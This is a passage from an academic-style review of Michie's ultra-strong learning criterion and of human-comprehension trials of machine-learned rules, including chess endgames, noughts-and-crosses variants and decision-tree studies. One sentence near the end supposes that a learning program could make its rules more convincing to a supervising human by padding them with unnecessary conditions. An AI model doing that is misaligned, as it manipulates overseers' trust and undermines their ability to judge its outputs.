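But performance is also relative. Samuel's program got better against weak opponents and worse against strong ones, so even the weak grade has no clear meaning until somebody specifies the opponents. The ultra-strong grade likewise needs a specified group of readers, and Ai and colleagues include the human population in their definition. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, accepts that different scientists may need different explanations, and he sees it as a merit of Michie's criterion that it makes explanation an empirical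 question. This reply works if anyone who quotes the result also names the readers, because "ultra-strong for computer science students" is a much smaller claim than "ultra-strong".

The limits of human memory make the grade somewhat less arbitrary, because all readers share them to some extent. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) connects these limits with Michie's human window. It conjectures that a learned theory will harm understanding if a person has to search through more possibilities than working memory can manage. Nobody could take in Thompson's table, though a skilled reader can handle more than a beginner by using familiar chunks.

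A harder problem is deciding how much of the teaching the machine did. Ai and colleagues point out that in earlier trials, people wrote templates by hand to turn learned programs into explanations. If readers improve, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the templates. Michie's criterion is about what the system itself can communicate, so such a trial tests the program and a human teacher together.

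### Whether teaching belongs in a definition of learning

The more basic objection is that whether something has learned does not depend on its usefulness to other people. A child who can ride a bicycle has learned to ride it, even if they cannot explain how. The experts who could not state their rules would be only weak learners by Michie's standard, although their skill was the reason for building expert systems. Scott argued that a definition should respect ordinary usage, in which learning and teaching are different things.

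Michie can accept most of this, because he did not deny that weak learning is learning. He had been stricter about expert systems in 1985, when he put software that could not explain itself in a different category, however well it performed. Under his 1988 criteria, opaque programs still count as machine learning but get a lower grade. The word "weak" still suggests that something is wrong with them, which needs a separate argument because it is a judgement about what people should want from machines.

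*Learning to Play* offers one. It places AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, in the weak grade along with most of modern machine learning, and claims that AI must achieve more than this to be truly useful in society. That claim is too strong, as King's example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes, shows. AlphaFold's public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and scientists can use a structure without knowing how the network arrived at it. Michie's demand is more convincing for work that people have to supervise, or for skills they want to learn themselves.

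The usual definition of machine learning is compatible with this demand. In Riddle's (1998) version, a program learns from experience *E*, with respect to tasks *T* and a performance measure *P*, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. *P* does not have to be accuracy. If the task is to teach people the a7 ending, *P* can be their scores on new positions, and a program that gets better at this with experience meets the definition. Muggleton and colleagues, however, contrast Michie's criteria with Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, which they describe as based on predictive accuracy alone. Dyoub and colleagues suggest that researchers came to concentrate on accuracy because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not.

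## Have machines taught people what they learned?

Four years before Michie named the ultra-strong grade, he and his colleagues began to study how much a person could learn from a machine. Their subject was John Roycroft, editor of *EG*, an international magazine about chess endgames. In October 1984 he set out to master the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, which a computer had solved but no person had. Michie and Hayes-Michie attached Roycroft's account, *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), to their report on the project.

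### Two bishops against a knight

Chess books had generally treated the ending of two bishops against a knight as a draw since 1851, when Kling and Horwitz published a defence that they thought the bishops could not break. In it, the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king close by. Roycroft questioned this verdict in 1972, and Ken Thompson later built a complete database of the ending at his suggestion. In 1983 the database showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, although the win can take 66 moves.

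Roycroft knew endgames extremely well, though he was not a chess master. In 1980 Kopec and Niblett tested him on won positions with a rook against a knight, the ending Quinlan used for his trees, and he played every move perfectly.

For the new ending, Roycroft could use any help he liked except the database itself. The books had little to offer. Thompson had given him 12 complete solutions of maximum length, and an independent researcher supplied three more, some of which turned out to be faulty. The solutions listed moves without reasons, so Roycroft had to find the ideas himself. He divided the longest wins into five phases:

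1. White frees a king or bishop that the black pieces have trapped, which takes 6 to 12 moves.
2. Black retreats in good order and reaches the defence of 1851 at about move 20.
3. White spends six or seven moves setting up one of probably only four positions that drive the black king out.
4. For some 23 moves, Black tries to set up the same defence again, and White prevents it.
5. White wins the knight in about a dozen more moves.

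The fourth phase is the hardest. Roycroft wrote that no book contained its moves and described its "excruciating slowness and mystery". A player can learn from his description what White has to prevent, but not how to prevent it.

In January 1985, with more than 200 pages of notes on his own thinking, Roycroft announced that he was ready. That spring he played ten positions against the database under tournament conditions, except that he could try out moves on a second board and ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without progress. He won eight positions and gave up on the other two after 70 and 69 moves. Overall, he made about 2.6 times as many moves as perfect play would have needed.

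Roycroft was then supposed to study with the database, which could give him the best moves and the remaining length of the win in any position, before playing ten new positions. Comparing the two results would have shown how much the database helped him, but he had not yet taken the second test when he wrote his account. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". They gave no second set of scores.

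Eight wins out of ten is impressive in an ending that was listed in the books as drawn. Roycroft expected future books to advise White to aim for the defence of 1851, because the way to win from there would be known in detail. So an expert willing to work for months can learn a good deal from a machine that gives no explanations. But Roycroft worked out the explanation himself. He is also only one learner, and a very unusual one, and nobody tested him on this ending before he saw Thompson's solutions.

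The next ending on the list, two bishops against a queen, raised a more basic doubt. Michie and Hayes-Michie printed the three replies they had from chess experts, without names. One player compared the queen to a sheepdog driving sheep into a pen while the king looks on. Another saw no special phases. The third divided the 71 moves into phases but then asked whether they were "really there". He suspected that no organised pattern could tell a player which manoeuvre to make next, although he thought teachers would devise patterns anyway, "real or imaginary". If he was right, a machine can play an ending perfectly even though there is no compact idea to learn from it.

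Michie and Hayes-Michie also tried using induction programs to teach children elementary algebra. They called the results of the pilot positive but gave no figures.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Roycroft's score does not show how much of his success came from the machine's solutions and how much from his own ability. Later researchers separated the two by comparing the average score of people who had the machine's explanation with that of people who had studied only examples. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai calls an explanation beneficial if the first group's average is higher and harmful if it is lower.

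Suppose a test has 15 questions. People who studied only examples get 9 right on average, a score of 0.60, and people who had the explanation get 11.25 right, a score of 0.75. The effect of the explanation is the difference, 0.15. If people who had the explanation got only 7.5 right, a score of 0.50, the effect would be −0.10.

Chance can produce differences like these when the groups are small. If each group had 29 people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, a difference would have to be at least about 0.105 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The gain of 0.15 would pass, and the loss of 0.10 would narrowly fail.

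By this measure, Roycroft's result would belong to the comparison group, because he had studied examples without an explanation.

### A definition that people could apply

The modern trials began with logic programs, which are sets of if-then statements about relations. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2017), Schmid, Zeller and colleagues defined comprehensibility so that researchers could estimate it by testing people. They compared programs learned with and without predicate invention, in which the learning program creates its own intermediate concepts.

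An example from Michie and Hayes-Michie shows why a relation invented by a program could help or hinder a reader. Cigol received two illegal chess positions, one with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, the other with them on c5 and d6. It proposed that such positions are illegal when the ranks of the two kings stand in a relation it called "p39", which holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. The user recognised the relation and named it "adjacent". That name makes the rule obvious to a chess player, who would otherwise have to work out what "p39" means from the pairs of numbers.

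Schmid and colleagues found that how well people understood a program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained concepts without meaningful names. An invented concept can therefore shorten a program without making it correspondingly easier to understand. This is some of the first evidence from readers for having an expert name each new concept, as Duce does.

In 2018 Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues claimed the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They chose Metagol, a learning program that might meet Michie's criterion, and tested it with people. The participants could not learn the target concept, a relation between things, from a set of examples, but they could apply it correctly when given Metagol's definition.

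This result fits Michie's wording closely. The people used the learned logic program directly, so a human translator deserves little of the credit. Because the examples alone taught them so little, the definition had plenty of room to help. But they only had to apply a definition, which is a smaller achievement than learning a skill such as playing a chess ending.

### One rule that helped and one that did harm

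Ai tested a simple skill, winning at noughts and crosses. A program called MIPlain learned separate rules for positions where the first player can win in one, two or three moves. People had given it the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. The rule for winning in two is to make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins by completing the other.

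Counting pairs saves work. If four squares are free after the player's move, someone who does not know the rule has to consider four replies and up to three answers to each, or up to 12 lines of play. Someone who knows the rule only has to look at the board once and count the pairs.

Ai first ran trials with noughts and crosses itself, on undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. None of these samples showed a consistent effect. Ai suggested that the adults knew the game too well to improve much and that the pupils had too much to take in.

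Ai therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and each territory has symbols for one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the layout makes the resemblance hard to see.

All participants learned the rules and the idea of a pair, and then answered 15 questions, five for each length of win. Next they practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and finding out which was correct. Half also received an explanation, in words and pictures, of why the correct move worked and what was wrong with the other. Finally, everyone answered rotated and flipped versions of the original questions. Ai recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose first scores were close to the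 average, 29 in each group.

| Length of win | What the machine's rule requires | Result for people who had the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete an island or a set of resources | No clear difference |
| Two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better (*p* = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then be in a position to win in two | Worse (*p* = 0.005) |

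*p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result below 0.05, but testing three types of position gives three chances of a fluke. A simple correction divides the limit by three, to about 0.017. Only the harm has a *p* below this limit, so the evidence that an explanation can make people worse is stronger than the evidence that it can help them.

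A separate trial with students at the University of Bamberg was inconclusive because only nine of them were suitable for the score analysis, and seven of those had received the explanation.

Ai also asked some participants to describe the strategy behind their moves. For wins in two moves, online participants who had received the explanation gave 2 good descriptions out of 37, compared with 1 out of 33 from those who had taught themselves. The Bamberg students did better, with 9 out of 23 from those who had received the explanation and 1 out of 9 from the self-taught. Nobody in any group gave a good description of how to win in three. People who gave good descriptions usually chose good moves, but most of the online participants could not state even the two-move rule, much like the experts who could not state their rules.

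### The cognitive window

To explain this pattern, Ai proposed a "cognitive window", which roughly quantifies the limits on memory and calculation in Michie's human window. An explanation falls outside the cognitive window if the rule is too complex to learn, or if applying the rule takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it.

The limit on complexity depends on the number of possible rules of the same size. MIPlain builds each if-then statement from one of *m* templates, with at most *j* conditions, using *p* basic concepts, so there are *m* × *p*^(1+*j*) possible statements. In the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, which gives 32. There are therefore 32², or 1,024, possible rules with two statements, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven.

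Ai estimated that the online participants could handle two statements and the students four. The rule for winning in three moves needs seven statements, so the theory predicts harm for both groups.

The limit on mental work is based on the number of symbols a person must handle while applying a rule. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the whole board and nine for its squares, and working out a single legal move takes 34. Applying the rule for winning in one move takes at least as many symbols as looking for the winning move, so the rule should not help. Applying the rule for winning in two moves takes fewer symbols than checking the opponent's replies, and the rule is short enough to learn.

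The theory fits all three results, but this is weaker support than it appears. Ai based the limits of two and four statements on how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe, then used those limits to explain why the same trial had found harm in three-move positions. A fair test would fix the limits first and predict the results of a new trial with different people. It is also unclear why the number of possible rules should matter to someone who has been given the correct one. Ai assumes that people search through possible rules even while they read an explanation. Ai also mentions a simpler account that does not need the formula, which is that people remembered only part of the long rule and made worse moves by following that part.

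Still, the trial shows that people can be given an explanation and not understand it, even when the rule is correct and comes with pictures. A designer who adds an explanation to every decision could leave some users worse off than if they had received none.

### Merging before sorting

If a long rule overwhelms people, a teacher can divide it into parts and teach them in order. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tests this with two skills, merging and sorting. Merging combines two lists that are already in order. To merge 2, 5, 9 with 3, 4, 8, a person compares the first number in each list, removes the smaller one, writes it down and repeats. Merge sort uses only this operation to sort a list. It treats each item as a list of one, merges these into ordered pairs, merges the pairs into fours, and so on. Sorting eight items this way takes at most 17 comparisons,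 while comparing every item with every other would take 28.

In the trial's four conditions, people learned merging either before or after sorting, with or without explanations of merging that came from machine-learned rules. One hypothesis was that learning merging first would help people to sort, and that the explanations would increase this advantage. For example, if learning merging first raised sorting scores by 5 points without the explanations and by 12 points with them, the explanations would have added 7 points to the advantage.

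The explanations covered merging, so learners who went on to discover merge sort had to work out the sorting method themselves. Ai and colleagues (2025) count the trial among the successes and write that the explanations helped people rediscover the method. This would be more interesting than teaching people a definition, because they would be using what they had learned to solve a different problem.

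### Higher ratings without better learning

In the trials with games and sorting, people had to write new explanation templates for each task. Ai and colleagues tried to automate this with large language models. Their trial is also a useful test of whether such models can judge whether an explanation is good.

The skill was choosing the most informative test. An electrical circuit contains exactly one faulty gate, and the learner chooses where to connect an extra power source to see whether a bulb lights up. The best test divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four gives 1 bit of information on average, two from six gives 0.81, and one from seven gives 0.54. ID3 uses the same entropy calculation to choose its tests, so the trial was in effect an attempt to teach people to choose questions as ID3 does.

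A logic-learning program called Hopper learned the strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. Two coding language models then described its programs in plain English, and two more general models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, condensed the descriptions into explanations. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini graded the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

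The models gave more than 6,000 grades. They graded the automatic explanations higher than the hand-made templates from the Island Game and sorting trials, even though Ai and colleagues think those templates worked on people. They also gave high grades to some explanations that made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure. The researchers found this error when they checked the top quarter by hand, and chose correct explanations for the trial.

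The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Of the remaining 144, 40 taught themselves from examples with feedback, 62 also received the automatic explanations, and 42 received short explanations that experts had written. Both groups with explanations also saw highlights in the feedback. Everyone then answered 15 questions, five on circuits and five on each of two related problems, to test whether the strategy carried over. A choice scored 1 if it was the best test available and 0 if it gave no information.

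| Problem | What the learner looks for | *p* for any difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | A faulty gate | 0.32 |
| Water pipes | A blockage | 0.85 |
| Ordered list | A given number | 0.41 |

None of these differences is close to significant in the preregistered analysis. Neither kind of explanation helped people overall, whether on the circuits they had practised with or on the other problems.

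The result makes a large benefit from the automatic explanations unlikely, but a trial of this size could have missed a modest one. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, it had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The trial also used only one set of language models, from early 2025 or before, and later models might write better explanations.

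Ai and colleagues then divided people by their score on the first question, with 56 in the higher group and 88 in the lower. Among the 56 high scorers, the short expert explanations led to better scores on circuits than either self-teaching (*p* = 0.046) or the automatic explanations (*p* = 0.038). The automatic explanations were no better than self-teaching (*p* = 0.75). On the ordered list, the expert explanations helped high scorers who read slowly. On the water pipes, they seemed to help high scorers who read quickly, but only on the difficult questions, and the comparison with self-teaching just missed significance (*p* = 0.052).

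These findings are weak evidence that short explanations work. A single question is a poor measure of ability, and splitting 56 people into three groups leaves fewer than 20 in each. Two levels of ability, two reading speeds and three problems also make 12 possible subgroups, a few of which will probably show a difference by chance. It is hard to see why careful readers should benefit on one problem and quick readers on another. Ai and colleagues rightly present the subgroup results as exploratory.

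They suggest that the automatic explanations were too long for such a simple task, and that the grading models did not penalise the extra length. This is plausible, since the expert versions stuck to the central rule. But the explanations differed in authorship as well as length, so the trial cannot separate the effects of each. A better comparison would include a short automatic explanation and a long expert one.

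The grades failed more clearly. Michie wanted to know whether people could use what a machine had learned, and in this case another machine's grades did not show this.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

The people in these trials were learning things that other people already knew. Chess is a harder test, because its strongest programs play far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game only by playing against itself. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and showed them to four top grandmasters, who became better at solving such positions.

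The study addresses Michie's hope that machines could teach experts something new. The grandmasters learned from well-chosen examples, much as apprentices learn from masters. Because AlphaZero is a neural network, it would not count as ultra-strong under Michie's original wording, however much the grandmasters improved. This seems more like a weakness in the wording than in the study.

The evidence is that four players improved, with no comparison to players who had not learned the concepts. If each player had an even chance of improving by luck, all four would improve one time in 16. Their chances may have been better than that, because players get used to an unfamiliar type of puzzle. A grandmaster could learn, for instance, that AlphaZero often plays moves that look strange, and choose such moves more often without grasping any particular concept.

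A comparison group could distinguish between these explanations. Its members would study AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions and then take the same test. If they improved just as much, the concepts would have added nothing. Without such a comparison, the result shows that grandmasters can get better at finding the kind of moves AlphaZero finds. This is worth knowing, since AlphaZero's ideas might have been too hard for them to learn, but it does not show what they learned or whether they would win more games because of it.

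### What the successes have in common

Explanations seem to help people most with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to state. People could use Metagol's definition although they could not discover it from examples, and the helpful rule for winning in two moves has only two conditions. People did not need the rule for winning in one move, and the rule for winning in three was too long. Many useful skills may not have such solutions, and the fourth phase of Roycroft's ending probably doesn't.

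People also supplied many of the ideas. In the Island Game, the researchers gave the program the concept of a pair, then taught the concept to all the participants before practice began. They also adjusted the wording of the explanations by hand. The machine's contribution was to combine familiar ideas into a rule, as ID3 had done with Shapiro's attributes. Predicate invention could let the machine contribute more, but readers may find new concepts hard to use if they lack good names.

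Muggleton and Schmid co-authored all five trials with logic programs. They deserve credit for reporting explanations that failed or did harm, but a success by researchers with no stake in the idea would be more convincing. The trials were also very small compared with the problems that worried Michie. The Island Game session lasted about an hour, and its most useful rule fits in one sentence, while Shapiro's solution to his chess ending has 49 tests.

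The most important gap in this evidence is that none of the trials both taught new knowledge and had a proper comparison group. Roycroft and the four grandmasters studied things that no person had known, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the machine's knowledge helped them. The trials that did compare groups taught a disguised version of noughts and crosses, a standard way to sort a list, and the habit of dividing possibilities in half. A human teacher could have explained all of these.

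## Are shorter rules easier to understand?

In the Island Game, a rule with two conditions helped people, and a rule that took seven statements harmed them. Length is an obvious possible explanation, and many researchers who build rule-learning programs use it as their only measure of comprehensibility. They count the nodes in a tree, or the rules in a set and the conditions in each rule, and assume that people will understand the smaller model better. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call this conventional wisdom and argue that it is partly wrong.

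### Why researchers count nodes and conditions

A learning program compares so many candidate rules as it runs that a panel of readers could not judge each one, but the program can count a rule's conditions almost instantly.

Programs need a preference for small rule sets even if nobody will read the rules. If no two examples contradict each other, a program can avoid errors on them by turning each one into a rule. For the soybean records, this would give 290 rules with 35 conditions each, and they would be almost useless for the next sick plant. A program that prefers short rules has to find something that many examples have in common, which usually works better on new cases.

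The minimum description length principle formalizes this preference. The program adds the length of the rules to the length of the corrections needed to get every example right, and it picks the smallest total. Suppose that listing all the verdicts without any rules takes 900 bits. A set of rules that gets every example right takes 600 bits, while a simpler set takes 200 bits plus 300 for its exceptions, so the program picks the simpler set, with a total of 500 bits.

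Researchers then used the same counts to measure how well people would understand the result. In 2000 Michael Pazzani, who studied how people react to learned rules, objected that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand, or that size is the only thing that matters. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) say that a tree with five nodes is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000, but that a designer can't conclude from this whether to aim for fewer nodes or shorter paths.

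Fürnkranz and his co-authors quote a counterexample from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver is told to take every left turn that doesn't lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions are short and easy to remember, but they would be miserable to follow.

A tree's node count also doesn't reflect its wording, its layout, or whether it contradicts what the reader knows about the subject. Shapiro's nine chess trees would still have 108 nodes if someone replaced every attribute name with a meaningless code.

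### What "easier" can mean

Fürnkranz and his co-authors distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which earlier studies had often confused. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if users are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply correctly but implausible.

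Many studies measure a third thing, which is whether people like a rule or think it is easy. This can differ from both of the others. For example, someone may like a short rule and still misapply it.

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) noted in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* that most research had gone into making models more accurate, and they tested the usual assumptions about format and size on people. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of the 2011 experiment among the sources here. Business students who had never used any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy,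 speed and confidence.

Decision tables did best. They were "single-hit" tables, in which every possible case matches exactly one entry, so a reader can stop at the first match. With larger models, the students gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. The link with size was weaker in parts of the study, but Huysmans and colleagues concluded that beyond some threshold a model is too complex to be useful in practice.

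This is evidence that smaller models are easier to understand, because the students had to use the models. However, Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the study does not report whether the students knew anything about the subject of the models, and not knowing it might have made the large ones harder. Tables may not always be better either, since Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study by Subramanian and others in which users preferred trees to tables.

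### Which features of a tree slow people down

Piltaver's team tested only trees and varied one feature at a time. They recruited 69 people at a research institute in Slovenia and a university in Croatia. Of these, 52 answered all 98 questions: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects, so that everyone would know the subject. Each tree had 3 to 11 leaves, the end points that assign a class.

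| Task | What the person had to do | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a given animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which properties would have to change to put the animal in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as not flying for birds | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

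People who can classify almost perfectly with a tree may thus be much worse at learning something new from it. Experience also mattered more in the harder tasks. In the last task, the experts got 89 per cent right and the students 64 per cent.

The feature that slowed people most consistently was question depth, Piltaver and colleagues' term for the number of tests between the top of the tree and the deepest leaf needed for the answer. In the classification task, the researchers made 18 comparisons between questions of different depth. People took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 of them and rated it significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but mainly when the question was not trivial. Neither depth nor the number of leaves had a statistically reliable effect on the number of mistakes.

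A large tree can therefore be quick to use if most cases leave it near the top. In a tree with three tests in a row and four leaves, if 70 per cent of cases are decided after one test, 20 per cent after two and 10 per cent after three, the average is 1.4 tests. If 10 per cent are decided after one test and 70 per cent after three, the average is 2.6, although the tree has the same number of leaves. Shapiro's top-level chess tree is closer to the second kind, since more than half of its positions go through all five tests.

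The participants also rated 11 trees as a whole, without a particular question to answer. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.74 with the sum of the depths of all the leaves. So the number of leaves predicts people's general impression of a small tree, but how quickly they answer a question depends more on where the answer is in the tree.

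Finally, people compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means the first tree is much more comprehensible and 0 means no difference.

| First version | Second version | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Simpler branches on the left | Random order | 0.56 |

Drawing the tree properly made a bigger difference to people's opinions than removing six of its ten leaves. Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be habit, because the participants had worked with the coloured diagrams throughout the survey. People were also slower and made more mistakes when they checked a statement that contained a negation, and this effect was larger than that of the tree's depth or number of leaves.

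None of the trees had more than 20 nodes, and the researchers warn against applying the results to large trees. Shapiro's undivided chess trees, with about 95 nodes, are far outside this range.

### New concepts cost more than extra lines

Lage's team studied which kind of complexity makes rules hardest for people to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, in the style of machine-learned ones, about which foods aliens prefer or which medicines suit them. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, and each question was about a different one, so they could not carry over what they had learned. They had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or say whether it would still be right after one fact changed.

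The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long. They estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
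| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both subjects, recipes and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect in either. Length had a significant effect in only one subject, which was recipes according to the paper's text, though the figures in its table suggest it was medicines.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think people coped with harder rules by taking longer. They expect that harder rules would lead to more mistakes if people had a time limit.

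The most surprising result is that naming a repeated condition slowed people down. If three lines of a rule set all contain the condition "rainy and weekend", the writer can repeat it each time or define it once as a "lazy day" and use that name instead. People took about 8 seconds longer with named concepts in the recipe questions and 13 seconds longer in the medicine questions.

The trial gave names little chance to be useful, though its result looks bad for structured induction, which depends on naming the parts of a problem. Each set of rules was about one alien, so a reader had to learn a definition, use it and then forget it. Readers also had to work through all of the concepts for every question. A chess player who learns what a skewer is can use the idea in later games, and most players know it already. To test structured induction fairly, researchers would have to let people use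 the same concepts over many questions and see whether learning the definitions was worth the time.

Meaningful names may still help less than people think. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that in the trial of invented concepts by Schmid and others, people who saw meaningful names did not consistently answer faster than those who saw meaningless ones. Piltaver's participants clearly preferred meaningful names, but their preference does not show that such names made them answer faster.

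Lage's team kept the number of lines at six when they varied the repetition, so they showed only that repetition does little harm when it adds no lines. Repetition in a decision tree also makes the tree larger, so their finding does not refute Cendrowska's complaint about trees.

### Experts who found rules too short

Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected a decision-tree program's rules as too short. The experts preferred a statistical method that showed a weight for every attribute and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it.

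A distinction Michalski had drawn between discriminative and characteristic rules helps to explain this. A discriminative rule contains just enough to tell one class from the others, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what members of the class have in common, so it would add that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. ID3 produces discriminative rules, and the short alternative in the soybean rule for purple seed stain is also discriminative. A plant pathologist might want that rule to mention discoloured seeds again, even if including them never changed a diagnosis.

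One solution is to keep the rule short and print the other typical features beside it. Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač called these features "supporting factors", and medical experts found rules more plausible with them.

Pazzani's own work with doctors is about a different problem, whether learned rules agree with what people already know. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) argued in *Beyond Concise and Colorful* that such agreement makes rules more intelligible to people. A program can easily learn a rule that contradicts this knowledge by accident. For example, if patients who failed a memory question happen to be slightly healthier than the rest in a small set of records, the program might use the failure as evidence against dementia.

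In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani and colleagues (2001) tested "monotonicity constraints", which stop a program from using a finding in the opposite direction to its usual meaning. They ran a rule learner on data about dementia and about the risk of intellectual disability, with and without the constraints. The constrained rules were at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. The experiment did not compare long rules with short ones, so it is not evidence against brevity itself. It shows that doctors care whether a rule uses findings in their usual direction, which the number of conditions does not measure.

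Knowledge of the subject may even reverse the effect of size. Fürnkranz reports that Allahyari and Lavesson asked students in 2011 to compare pairs of models. The students found larger models more understandable for labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller models more understandable for contact lenses, a subject they were not expected to know. Piltaver's team cite the same study as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand, so it does not firmly support either view.

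### Do people find longer rules more plausible?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim asked paid online participants in the United States, Britain and Canada which of two machine-learned rules was more plausible, and how strongly they preferred it. Both rules led to the same kind of conclusion. They usually covered about the same number of examples with about the same accuracy, but one was often longer.

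The mushroom data show how different such rules can look. One rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. It covers 2,160 mushrooms, all poisonous. Another covers 2,192, also all poisonous, but has five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring.

The table gives the correlation between the difference in length and people's preference. It would be 1 if preference rose perfectly with length, and 0 if there were no relation.

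| Subject of the rules | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | |

The first two correlations in the middle column are statistically significant, so people preferred longer rules in those two subjects and had no clear preference in the other two.

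The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether people had misread the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. A reader who takes "and" this way in a rule will think each added condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it covers fewer. The researchers added test questions to screen out people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. The new questions also excluded many more people. For mushrooms, 44 per cent failed the entry quiz, up from 13 per cent, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways.

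Fürnkranz and colleagues connect their results with a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about a politically active young woman called Linda, 85 per cent of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But preferring a longer rule is not necessarily the same mistake, because adding a condition to the "if" part can make the conclusion more likely, just as a second symptom can make a diagnosis more likely.

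A third experiment found a clearer weakness in people's judgement. When shown how many films each rule covered and how often it was right, people favoured the rules with the higher success rate but ignored the number of films. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53 per cent). With only 55 films, chance can easily move the result by seven points, so the one-point difference means nothing. Longer rules tend to fit fewer cases more closely, so people who judge by the percentage will often choose them for no good reason.

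People also liked rules with at least one condition they considered relevant. For the rules about cities, the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition predicted preference slightly better than the average relevance of all its conditions. A longer rule has more chances to include a relevant condition.

These experiments did not test whether people could use the rules. The researchers had chosen topics in which people would understand a rule but could not reliably tell whether it was true. The results are compatible with those of Huysmans, because a person may find a rule with five conditions more convincing than a rule with one and still make more mistakes when using it. This should worry a supervisor who has to decide whether to trust a machine, since a program could make its rules more convincing by adding unnecessary conditions.

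### Choosing a tree by testing readers

Researchers can measure how well people understand a decision tree rather than infer it from the tree's size. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* reports an experiment in which people learned to use decision trees to identify patients who needed further tests for cancer. How well they understood a tree varied with its characteristics. The researchers used these results to build a model that predicts how well people will understand a tree, and then used the model to choose among trees. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, people understood the chosen trees significantly better and classified cases more accurately.

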